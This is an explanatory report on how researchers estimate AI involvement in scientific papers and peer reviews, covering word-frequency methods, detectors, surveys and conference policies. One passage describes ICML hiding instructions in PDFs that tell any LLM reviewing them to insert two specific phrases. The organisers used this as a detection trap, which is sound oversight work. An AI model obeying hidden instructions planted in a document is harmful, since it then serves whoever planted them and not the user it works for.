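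A group of words gives a higher minimum than a single word, because an abstract counts if it contains any word in the group. A group of 291 rare words produced an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a group of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "within", produced 13.4. The published figure of at least 13.5% is the average of the two. The groups share no words, so their agreement is reassuring, although both rely on the same kind of extrapolation.

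This minimum is lower than it needs to be. Some abstracts that an LLM edited would have contained "potential" anyway, and they add nothing to the excess. Holzwarth and colleagues derive a better bound. Let b be the share of papers that an LLM helped write. A fraction p_human of papers written without an LLM contain a given word, and so do a fraction p_LLM of AI-assisted papers. The fraction of all papers containing it is then:

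q = (1 − b) × p_human + b × p_LLM

Solving for b gives:

b = (q − p_human) ÷ (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can estimate p_human from the old trend, but they can't observe p_LLM, because nobody knows which papers are AI-assisted. Liang's team has to estimate it from text made with its own prompts. Holzwarth and colleagues rely instead on the fact that no fraction can exceed 1. Putting 1 in place of p_LLM makes the denominator as large as it could be, and so gives the smallest possible b:

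b ≥ (q − p_human) ÷ (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. This implies that LLMs touched at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts, rather than the 17% given by the excess alone. Out of 100 abstracts, 33 would have contained "these" anyway, and 17 of the other 67 now do too. Even if LLMs put the word into every abstract they touched, they must have touched a quarter of those 67, and there is no reason to think they touched a smaller share of the 33.

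The 25% estimate is still too low because LLMs don't put "these" into every abstract they help write. But nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one word from a long enough list. A hypothetical example in which LLMs have helped with 60% of abstracts shows the effect of using a longer list.

| | One word | A set of words |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in abstracts written without an LLM | 33% | 70% |
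| Appears in AI-assisted abstracts | 60% | 98% |
| Appears in all abstracts | 49% | 87% |
| Excess | 16 points | 17 points |
| Lower bound on the AI-assisted share | 24% | 56% |

The excess hardly changes, but the bound more than doubles and comes close to the true 60%.

Holzwarth and colleagues started from 379 marker words and built sets of different sizes, adding the rarest words first. They discarded sets that gave very uncertain results and kept the one with the highest lower bound, which was 68% for abstracts in December 2025. Nearly every paper usually contains at least one word from the best sets, so p_LLM, the share of papers written with AI that contain such a word, must be close to 1. They therefore treat the bound as an estimate of the actual share of papers written with AI.

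In simulated collections, the method's estimates were always within two percentage points of the true share. But human vocabulary didn't change in the simulation, so this result confirms the arithmetic without testing whether the old trend would have continued.

### Estimates for whole papers

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to 1.2 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. They estimated that the share with signs of LLM use rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and that it was 89% in December 2025. Kobak, who worked on both studies, told Wang Fang that he at first suspected a calculation error and accepted the result only after repeated checks.

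Some parts of a paper show more signs of LLM use than others. These are the estimates for December 2025:

| Section | Whole section | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |

Comparing passages is fairer than comparing whole sections because sections differ so much in length. A passage from the Discussion is about twice as likely to show signs of LLM use as one from the Methods. Authors use the Discussion to explain what their results mean, so LLM use there, if it goes beyond polishing, bears more directly on who decides what a paper says. Kobak told Wang Fang he also worries that an LLM might invent data in the Results, and that LLM-written introductions could distort a field's accepted views.

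Countries differ even more than sections. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 82% for papers from China, 55% for Japan, 53% for Germany and 39% for the United States. They used one set of marker words for every country, and that set gives only 68% for the whole collection, so some of these figures are probably too low. Kobak and colleagues also caution that native English speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

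In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Kyle Siler analysed 7.3 million full texts from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. He scored each article by how often it used 228 words that had become much more common after 2022. He estimates that LLMs influenced 12% of articles in 2023 and 57% in 2025, with higher rates at lower-ranked institutions and young for-profit publishers. Holzwarth and colleagues think his method underestimates the share. The method compares the spread of scores before and after 2022 and assumes that human and AI-assisted articles never have the same score, but an article lightly edited by an LLM can easily score within the pre-2022 range.

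*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, by Serat Saad and Yuan-Sen Ting, counts every occurrence of 38 marker words in the full text of 207,111 papers. Saad and Ting used 392 papers whose authors said they had used an LLM to measure how common these words are in AI-assisted writing. The estimated share of papers written with LLM assistance rises from 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

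The estimated increase from 2025 to 2026 is less certain than it looks. Marker words were about two and a half times as common as their old rate in both years, but papers with declared LLM use contained fewer of them in 2026, so the model attributes the same number of words to more AI-assisted papers. The result therefore depends on whether authors who didn't declare their LLM use write like the few who did. The 2025 estimate rises by 22 points if declared papers use marker words twice as heavily as undeclared AI-assisted papers, and falls by 4 points if they use them half as heavily.

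Simple excess counts give lower figures in other fields as well. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 were AI-assisted, close to the 13.5% that Kobak and colleagues found for biomedicine with a similar method. Its estimate rose to 26.9% for 2025. A stricter count for 2025, which requires several marker words, ranges from 12.9% in geotechnical journals to 34.6% in construction journals.

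Richard She used a detector, Pangram, instead of word counts. It scored overlapping passages of several hundred words and flagged at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of papers from 2025. It flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. He also removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten old papers and had LLMs write replacements. Pangram classified every section written by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as fully AI-generated, but only seven of the ten abstracts by GPT-5.1, which was then so new that Pangram had not fully adapted to it. He didn't test sections that an LLM had only edited.

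The flagged papers cluster in certain countries and laboratories. The share was 32% for South Korean institutions, 26% for Chinese ones and 7.4% for American ones. Six papers looked entirely AI-generated, and Richard She also checked 18 other papers from 2025 by their senior authors. Only two of the 18 appeared fully human-written.

### Why the figures for 2025 differ

| Study | Papers | What it estimates | Result |
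|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Minimum share processed by an LLM | 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer-science abstracts, September 2024 | Share of sentences that an LLM changed substantially | 22.5% |
| Richard She | 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with at least one AI-written passage | 12.4% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy full texts, 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM use | 54% |
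| Siler | Full texts from four publishers, 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM use | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical full texts, 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM use | 77% |

Most of the gap between 12% and 77% probably comes from differences in what counts as AI involvement. Richard She found hardly any AI-written passages in papers from 2022 to 2024, yet Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52% of papers from 2024 show signs of LLM use. Both can be right if LLMs mostly made changes too small to turn a whole passage into AI prose. This fits what authors report, since nearly all the astronomy papers that declare LLM use mention grammar, clarity or language editing. Other passage counts are also low. *SnapJudge* found 17.6% among mathematical proofs from August 2026, which is much closer to Richard She's figure than to the word counts.

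The choice of journals also affects the estimates. Richard She's sample includes *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where he found very little AI text. Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 7 points for those three journals in 2024, compared with 21 points for the publisher MDPI. Holzwarth and colleagues studied more papers from *Scientific Reports*, a high-volume journal, than from any other journal.

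Estimates of the share of papers written with AI also depend on the method and the length of the text, most clearly for biomedical papers from 2024. The old method put the share at 13.5% or more, while the new one gives 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers. Most of the increase from 13.5% to 31% comes from replacing a loose lower bound with an estimate, though the abstracts also come from a different database. The increase to 52% reflects the greater length of a full paper.

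None of the high figures measures the AI-generated share in the strict sense. Richard She's count comes closest, at six papers out of 5,077, or 0.1%. It covers only 13 journals, some of them highly selective, and the share may well be higher in journals with weaker editing.

### Would human vocabulary have kept to its old trend?

Every word-frequency estimate for 2025 depends on how often people would have used the marker words without LLMs. Kobak and colleagues show how unusual the recent changes are. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic changed vocabulary far more, but through words for new topics, mostly nouns such as "coronavirus". The words that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic, and two-thirds of them were verbs.

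Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 suspected marker words in 1.25 million MDPI articles. The word "enhance" appeared in 28.1% of articles in 2021, 29.2% in 2022 and 65.3% in 2025. Had the slight rise before ChatGPT continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 32.5%. From this word alone, the formula of Holzwarth and colleagues gives a lower bound of 0.328 ÷ 0.675, or 49%, on the share of 2025 articles written with LLM help. MDPI's authors seem to use LLMs more than most, but it is hard to see what else could have doubled the use of "enhance" in three years.

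Estimates based on large sets of marker words are more sensitive to the assumed trend. At least one word from the set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries appeared in 83% of all papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. Their 68% estimate implies that the 2025 figure would have been about 84% without LLMs, and other assumptions give quite different estimates.

| Assumed share of papers with a marker word in 2025 without LLMs | AI-assisted share |
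|---|---|
| 84% | 69% |
| 87% | 62% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 94% | 17% |

An error of a few points in the trend could make the estimate 10 or 20 points too high. But for the true figure to be as low as Richard She's 12.4%, human use of these words would have had to rise by about 11 points in three years, after a trend of almost no increase.

The British figure is much less secure. Marker words appeared in 91% of British papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, and the estimate of 28% implies that 93% would have contained them in 2025 without AI. If the true expectation was 92%, the AI-assisted share was 38%, and if it was 94%, the share was 17%. The South Korean estimate is much less sensitive to this assumption, because marker words rose from 72% to 96% of papers. Even if the expected level was 80%, the AI-assisted share would be 80%, not far below the published 85%. The difference between the two countries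 is therefore almost certainly real, although the size of the British share is uncertain.

Saad and Ting found a more serious weakness when they applied the formula of Holzwarth and colleagues to ten neutral words, including "galaxy", "observed" and "sample". There is no reason to expect LLMs to favor these words, so the estimate should have been close to zero, but it was 51%, slightly more than the 47% they got from marker words. The median paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The formula then magnifies small changes. If 98% of papers are expected to contain a word from the set and 99% do, it divides the 1-point difference by the 2% expected to contain none, which gives 50%.

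Holzwarth and colleagues report no such test for biomedical papers, so longer papers may have inflated their 77%. Their trend allows for steady growth in length, but not for acceleration. However, length can't explain their results for 255-word passages. In 2025, 57% of random passages from the Discussion showed signs of LLM use. Each passage came from a different paper, so if that estimate is right, at least 57% of the papers contained such signs somewhere. "More than half" is therefore a safer conclusion for 2025 than 77%.

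People in different fields and countries also wrote differently before LLMs existed. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 492,000 abstracts from 2020 and used the results in a mixture model. They ran the model on abstracts from 2021, when the true AI share was practically zero. With one set of word frequencies for everyone, the model estimated an average AI share of 4.4%. The estimate was 9% for the United States but at most about 1% for Russia. It was 17% for economics and management, and below 1% for mathematics.

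Using separate word frequencies for each of the 234 combinations of country and field removed most of these differences, although the average error stayed at 4% to 5%. Wu and Yao conclude that a single standard overstates LLM use for 2025 in the United States, Britain and, to a lesser extent, China, and understates it in Russia, Brazil and Japan.

This is a problem for studies that compare groups. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), for example, linked LLM use to faster publication, and according to Wu and Yao the effect was strongest among non-native English speakers. It is less of a problem for Holzwarth and colleagues, who compare each country with its own past. An error of 4 or 5 points is also too small to account for the overall level of their estimates, which is more than half. But the test stops in 2021, so it can't show how people's vocabulary would have changed after that.

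Marker words themselves don't stay the same. Thelwall and Kousha found that 30 of their 80 words became less common in 2025.

| Word | Share of MDPI articles, 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 29.8% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Authors may be avoiding the declining words, or newer LLMs may use them less. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer LLMs such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek favour "via" and "beyond" in titles. The two words did not become clearly more common than expected in real titles until 2025. A list of words from 2024 will therefore miss more AI-assisted papers every year, and anyone who keeps using it could mistake a change in vocabulary for a decline in LLM use.

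When people imitate LLM vocabulary, they push the estimates the other way, but the evidence of imitation is hard to interpret. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) reports that five synonyms of "crucial" also became more common in biomedical abstracts, though less sharply. If LLMs were only replacing other words with "crucial", its synonyms should have become rarer. LLMs may favour the whole group, or people may have started to stress importance more often. Saad and Ting point out that even neutral words may carry some LLM influence, which would make them an imperfect standard for comparison.

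A marker word is weak evidence that any single paper was written with AI. Even if LLMs caused the entire rise in the use of "crucial", about half of the MDPI articles that contained the word in 2025 would have contained it anyway.

### Papers with a known history

Researchers could resolve part of the disagreement by running every method on the same papers. They could take a few thousand from PubMed Central, score the passages with a current detector, count marker words per thousand words, and repeat the excess-vocabulary calculation with neutral words. If the neutral words gave a high share in these papers too, the 77% estimate would need to be lowered.

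That still wouldn't show which method is right, because nobody knows how the authors wrote those papers. AI companies have some of the missing evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of over 600 scientists, lists preparing manuscripts among the main uses. These records show that scientists ask for help with writing, but not how much of that help ends up in published papers. Authors' own statements give only a minimum. According to Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use.

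A better study would choose published papers at random and ask the authors, in confidence, for their drafts and chat histories. Some would refuse, perhaps especially those who relied most on an LLM. Publishers could reduce that problem by asking for the records at submission, without showing them to the editors who decide whether to accept the paper.

Even a few hundred well-documented papers would help estimate both unknowns in the formula. The AI-assisted papers would show how often marker words appear in such work, so researchers would not have to assume that p_LLM is close to 1. They would also show whether the LLM had corrected the grammar or supplied the argument. The papers written without an LLM would give a current value for p_human, which would reflect any habits their authors had picked up from reading AI text.

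## How many peer reviews are written by AI?

At the largest machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of recent peer reviews look AI-generated, and more than half show some AI involvement. Researchers know much less about journals and other fields, where few reviews are public.

Peer reviewers advise editors or conference organisers on whether to accept a submitted paper, and their advice affects careers and funding. Readers can check the experiments or proofs in a paper even if an LLM polished it, but a review contains little besides the reviewer's judgment. If an LLM supplied that judgment, the editors or organisers did not get what they asked for, even if the review is good.

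Most of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Its reviewers write in the autumn before each conference, so the ICLR 2024 reviews were the first written after ChatGPT's release.

### The first estimates

Liang's team applied their mixture model of word frequencies to peer reviews before they applied it to papers. They estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified about 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. They found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for Nature journals. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (Shen and Wang, 2026) cites these results.

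Liang (2026) reports in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* that proofreading alone could not explain the rise at the conferences. The estimated share was higher in reviews filed close to the deadline and in those by reviewers who reported low confidence or seldom replied to authors. This pattern would be expected if hurried or unsure reviewers relied on LLMs, but the correlations don't prove that they did.

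In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted whole reviews instead of sentences. They ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024, and it flagged 17.4%. After subtracting its average false-positive rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, they estimated that 15.8% were AI-assisted. They treat this as a minimum because they didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed.

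Shen and Wang trained their own detector and found that the share of AI-generated reviews in a sample from ICLR rose from 7% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 2% to 12%, with the sharpest increase in the last quarter of 2024. Journals seem to have followed the conferences after a delay. The 12% figure comes from 50 flagged reviews out of 406, and Shen and Wang trained the detector on AI examples from only one LLM. False positives are unlikely to explain the rise, since the detector flagged only two of 3,824 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023.

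Reviewers also seem to write with LLMs more than authors do. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the mixture model to individual documents and counted those with an estimated LLM share above 15%. In the latest ICLR they studied, 27% of reviews and 3% of papers passed that threshold.

### The scan of ICLR 2026

The most widely quoted figure comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). Bradley Emi of Pangram Labs ran the company's EditLens model on the reviews for ICLR 2026. The model classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and more than half as at least lightly AI-edited.

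As a check, Emi also ran the model on reviews from 2022. It classified none of them as fully AI-generated, about one in 1,000 as lightly edited and one in 10,000 as heavily edited. But Pangram Labs sells the detector, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection.

An independent test supports part of his result. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) collected 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs write, expand or polish reviews of the same papers. Pangram detected 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, although some of the human reviews may have been in its training data.

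However, the check on 2022 reviews can't show how often EditLens mistakes a polished review for a generated one, because hardly anyone was polishing reviews with an LLM then. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished reviews simply "AI". If people had written all 75,800 ICLR reviews and then polished them in the same way, that rate would produce about 2,350 flags, far fewer than the actual 15,899. The rate was higher when the LLM also received the paper or wasn't told to preserve the content, because it then tended to add its own points.

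A harder case is a reviewer who writes the main points and has an LLM expand them, so that most of the wording comes from the LLM. Saha and colleagues imitated this by having an LLM expand notes that averaged 163 words into reviews of 679 words. They conclude that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, tried to detect who supplied the content. Their method has four steps:

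1. An LLM splits the review into separate claims. The method keeps those that evaluate the paper, suggest changes or ask questions.
2. Three different LLMs write reviews of the same paper with the same score.
3. The program measures how closely each claim in the original review matches the nearest claim in the AI reviews.
4. A classifier combines these similarities with features of the wording, such as its predictability, and labels the review human, LLM-refined or AI-generated.

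The method works because LLMs tend to raise the same points about a paper, while people raise more unusual ones. Polishing a human review hardly changes its similarity to the AI reviews.

Sem-Detect classified 5% of reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated, while EditLens classified 24% that way. Sem-Detect caught only about two-thirds of AI reviews from LLMs it hadn't seen in training, but correcting for missed reviews would raise its 5% to at most about 8%. The remaining gap could be reviews in which a person supplied the points and an LLM wrote the prose, or AI reviews whose points differ from those of the three comparison LLMs. Duarte and colleagues had no record of how reviewers wrote these reviews, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

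Sem-Detect also put 61% of the reviews in the LLM-refined group. That share is probably too high, because in tests Sem-Detect put 35% of reviews written entirely by humans in the same group.

### How two conferences responded

The day after Emi's post, ICLR restated its rules: reviewers had to disclose any LLM use, and they were responsible for false claims or invented references in their reviews. Penalties could include rejection of the reviewer's own papers. In its retrospective, ICLR says it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both flagged a review as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, were to treat a flag as one sign of low quality, as they would if a review were very short. This was a sensible use of the detectors, since neither could show whose judgment a review contained.

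In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes a different method that ICML used to detect LLM-written reviews. The organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling an LLM to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. Human readers wouldn't see the instructions, and the chance of picking the same pair of phrases at random was below one in ten billion.

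The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. The test caught only careless copying, and the organisers say it was easy to evade, so 795 is a minimum.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found signs of much wider use. They ran Pangram on a sample of ICML reviews and estimated that 48% of reviews were AI-generated or mixed for papers under the ban, and 63% for papers under the limited-use policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. The survey figure may be lower partly because the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught and because others did not want to admit breaking a rule.

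| Study | Reviews | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang's team | ICLR 2024 | Sentences that ChatGPT substantially modified | 11% |
| Russo Latona and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted or AI-generated reviews, minimum | 16% |
| Shen and Wang | ICLR 2025 | Reviews classified as AI-generated | 20% |
| Shen and Wang | *Nature Communications*, 2025 | Reviews classified as AI-generated | 12% |
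| Emi | ICLR 2026 | Reviews classified as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| Duarte and colleagues | ICLR 2026, sample | Reviews with AI-like wording and content | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026, LLMs banned | Reviews classified as AI-generated or mixed | 48% |
| Kim and colleagues | ICML 2026, limited use allowed | Reviews classified as AI-generated or mixed | 63% |

### Effects on scores and acceptance

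Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024, where scores ran from 1 to 10. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average. When an AI-assisted review and a human one had different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a paper on a similar topic with only human reviews. The two papers' scores had to be identical except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with a paper with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

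About half of the 7,404 submissions had at least one AI-assisted review. If the 3.1-point effect applied to all of those, it would have changed the outcome for roughly 110 papers. Conference places are limited, so other papers would have missed out.

Chance has a much larger effect on decisions. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated the selection of papers for ICLR 2027 from the reviewers' first scores. If fresh reviewers repeated the process, fewer than half of the accepted papers would be accepted again. Unlike chance, however, lenient AI-assisted reviews would consistently favour the papers that happened to receive them.

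The matching doesn't prove that AI caused the higher scores, because people who use LLMs may be more lenient reviewers anyway. Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general. Because more of the AI-assisted papers were weak, these reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers until the researchers accounted for paper quality.

Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when reviewers choose whether to use an LLM. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers who would accept either policy to a ban on LLMs or to limited LLM use. They compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07. In a separate comparison, they randomly moved 1,686 papers from limited use to the ban. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for those papers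 and 26.5% for the papers that stayed under limited use.

These results don't rule out an effect of AI on individual reviews, because the ban changed behaviour only moderately. Pangram classified 48% of reviews by the banned group as human-written, compared with 35% for the other group. If AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, a difference in use of 13 percentage points would raise the average by only about 0.06, which is within the margin of error. The limited-use policy also prohibited reviewers from delegating their judgment. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the choice of policy made little difference to scores, but little evidence about reviews written entirely by an LLM.

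### Dictated or delegated?

A high AI share among reviews, unlike one among papers, might mean that LLMs helped decide which papers got published. Emi believes that many reviewers delegated the decision to an LLM, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and an LLM that only rephrased a reviewer's opinion would not change the score. But lenient reviewers might be more likely to use an LLM. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* also mentions earlier community analyses that found the opposite pattern, with AI-generated reviews being harsher.

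Sharma and colleagues provide evidence that many reviewers who used AI still contributed some judgments of their own. When the researchers had LLMs write entire reviews, the ratings were so similar that they barely separated strong papers from weak ones. AI-assisted reviews from real conferences had much less of this problem.

Some reviewers admit to using an LLM for part of the work. In the ICML survey, 14.8% of those under the limited-use policy said they had used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% to draft an outline or parts of the review, both of which the policy prohibited. The survey also found that 40.7% said they had used an LLM to check technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. Many blamed their workload, which is growing. By early November 2026, ICLR 2027 had received 125,048 reviews, which Arbuzov and colleagues estimate took 188 working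 years.

Reviews delegated to AI aren't necessarily bad. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made.

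The stronger objection is that a conference asks several people for independent opinions, and several copies of one LLM can't provide them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. When an LLM rewrote the papers without improving the science, their AI scores rose by 0.45 points.

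Baumann and colleagues also analysed the real ICLR 2026 reviews, using Emi's labels. The AI-generated reviews were slightly more alike than the rest. Human scores predicted the final decisions better than AI scores did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. This difference may be weak evidence of whose judgment was better, because area chairs knew which reviews both detectors had flagged and may have given them less weight, and averages over more reviews tend to predict better.

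To tell whether a reviewer used an LLM to write up their own judgment or to judge the paper for them, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought beforehand. A conference could ask reviewers to submit a score and their main reasons before using an LLM, then compare these with the finished review. If the LLM only expanded the reviewer's notes, the score and main criticisms should stay the same. If the reviewer relied on the LLM's judgment, the important criticisms would appear only in the finished review.

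Some reviewers would get the notes from an LLM too. Conferences could reduce that problem by providing an LLM that records its conversations, as some ICML respondents suggested, although reviewers could still use another one. As with authors, researchers could also ask a random sample of reviewers for their notes and chat histories in confidence.

Testing whether reviewers notice mistakes in a paper would be less informative, because a reviewer who misses an error may still have read the paper. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws.

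## When does AI help become AI authorship?

A reviewer who has an LLM tidy up some criticisms has judged the paper, and a reviewer who asks the LLM for the criticisms has not. Both may submit much the same prose. Every AI share has this problem, because a single figure merges four contributions to a text:

- Ideas: the question, the argument, the opinion or the plot.
- Evidence: the data, sources, calculations and experiences behind it.
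- Wording: the sentences that readers see.
- Final approval: the decision that the text is right and ready to publish.

There is no single percentage of AI text at which help becomes authorship. Detectors and word counts measure only the wording, which matters more in some kinds of text than in others. A novel's wording is a large part of what its author made, whereas editors ask for a peer review to get the reviewer's ideas.

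### A translated finding and a borrowed argument

Suppose an ecologist in Brazil counts fish in a river for three years, concludes that a new dam has halved their numbers, and writes a paper in Portuguese. An LLM translates the paper into English, and the ecologist checks the translation. Suppose also that a student with no data asks an LLM whether dams harm fish. The student likes the answer and retells it in different words, keeping its argument and examples.

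| | Ecologist's paper | Student's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Ecologist | LLM |
| Evidence | Ecologist | LLM, drawing on published work |
| Wording | LLM | Student |
| Final approval | Ecologist | Student |
| Would a text-based measure flag it? | Probably | Probably not |

The measure correctly identifies who produced the wording in both cases, but anyone who takes its result as a sign of who did the thinking will credit the wrong party each time.

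If the student had retyped the LLM's answer word for word, a detector would probably have flagged the essay too, because detectors analyze the text and not how it was entered. The ecologist and the student would then have the same result, although the ecologist spent three years on the research and the student spent a few minutes copying.

Real projects are often more mixed than this. Visokay and colleagues disclose in their study of the web that coding agents helped them extract the web pages and write the modelling software. They also used AI to find relevant literature, get feedback, design figures and edit the manuscript. AI therefore had some part in the evidence and the wording, and its feedback may have influenced the ideas. The researchers say they reviewed all of it and take full responsibility. A detector run on their paper could at most pick up the editing.

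Researchers have begun to test whether they can trace ideas separately from wording. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) starts with 12,660 peer reviews, nearly all written before capable LLMs were widely available. Three LLMs paraphrased the reviews, expanded a few of each reviewer's criticisms into a full review, or reviewed the submitted paper from scratch. GPT-4o then judged whether the point of each sentence came from the human source.

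| What the LLM did | Point came from the person | Partly from each | Point came from the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased a full review | 82–91% | 2–7% | 6–9% |
| Expanded a few criticisms | 7–27% | 69–86% | 3–5% |

Paraphrasing mostly left the reviewer's ideas intact, although GPT-4o found new points in 6% to 9% of the sentences. When an LLM expanded a reviewer's notes, most sentences developed one of the reviewer's points further, so labeling each sentence "human" or "AI" would misdescribe most of them.

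A program that Zou and colleagues trained on these sentences identified who had written the wording about 96% of the time. The source of the idea was much harder to identify. Programs initially achieved an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of about 90%, but they did so largely by recognising LLM prose, and the score fell to about 60% once the researchers removed telltale features of style.

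Some differences in content remained. About 28.0% of human points drew on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7% of LLM points, which mostly repeated what the paper said or would have applied to almost any paper in the field. These results suggest that ideas can be traced, but they come from simulated reviews that another LLM labelled, so they don't show that anyone can do it reliably in practice.

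### What researchers say they use AI for

Surveys can ask about ideas and evidence directly. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, summarise several. In one, a 2024 survey of 1,711 academics worldwide, the most common research uses of generative AI were translation (13.5%), proofreading (13%), drafting (12.5%) and help with literature reviews (12.5%). Drafting was almost as common as proofreading, so some researchers use AI for more than polishing their own sentences.

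Other surveys found very different levels of use. Among 456 urologists, 58% said they had used ChatGPT for academic writing. Among 226 clinical researchers, 19% had used LLMs in publications, mostly for grammar and formatting, and most of these users had not acknowledged it. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. All date from 2024 or earlier, so they probably understate current use.

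Published papers rarely disclose AI use. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, the study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University that found only 76 disclosures, shows the disclosure rate rising slowly, from about 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. He and Bu estimate that AI use was by then about 40 times as common as disclosure.

Most leading journals have rules on AI use. For a 2026 study in *PNAS*, He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy they could identify. They then used a mixture model to estimate the amount of AI text in 5.2 million papers. That amount grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy, with no statistically significant difference in monthly growth.

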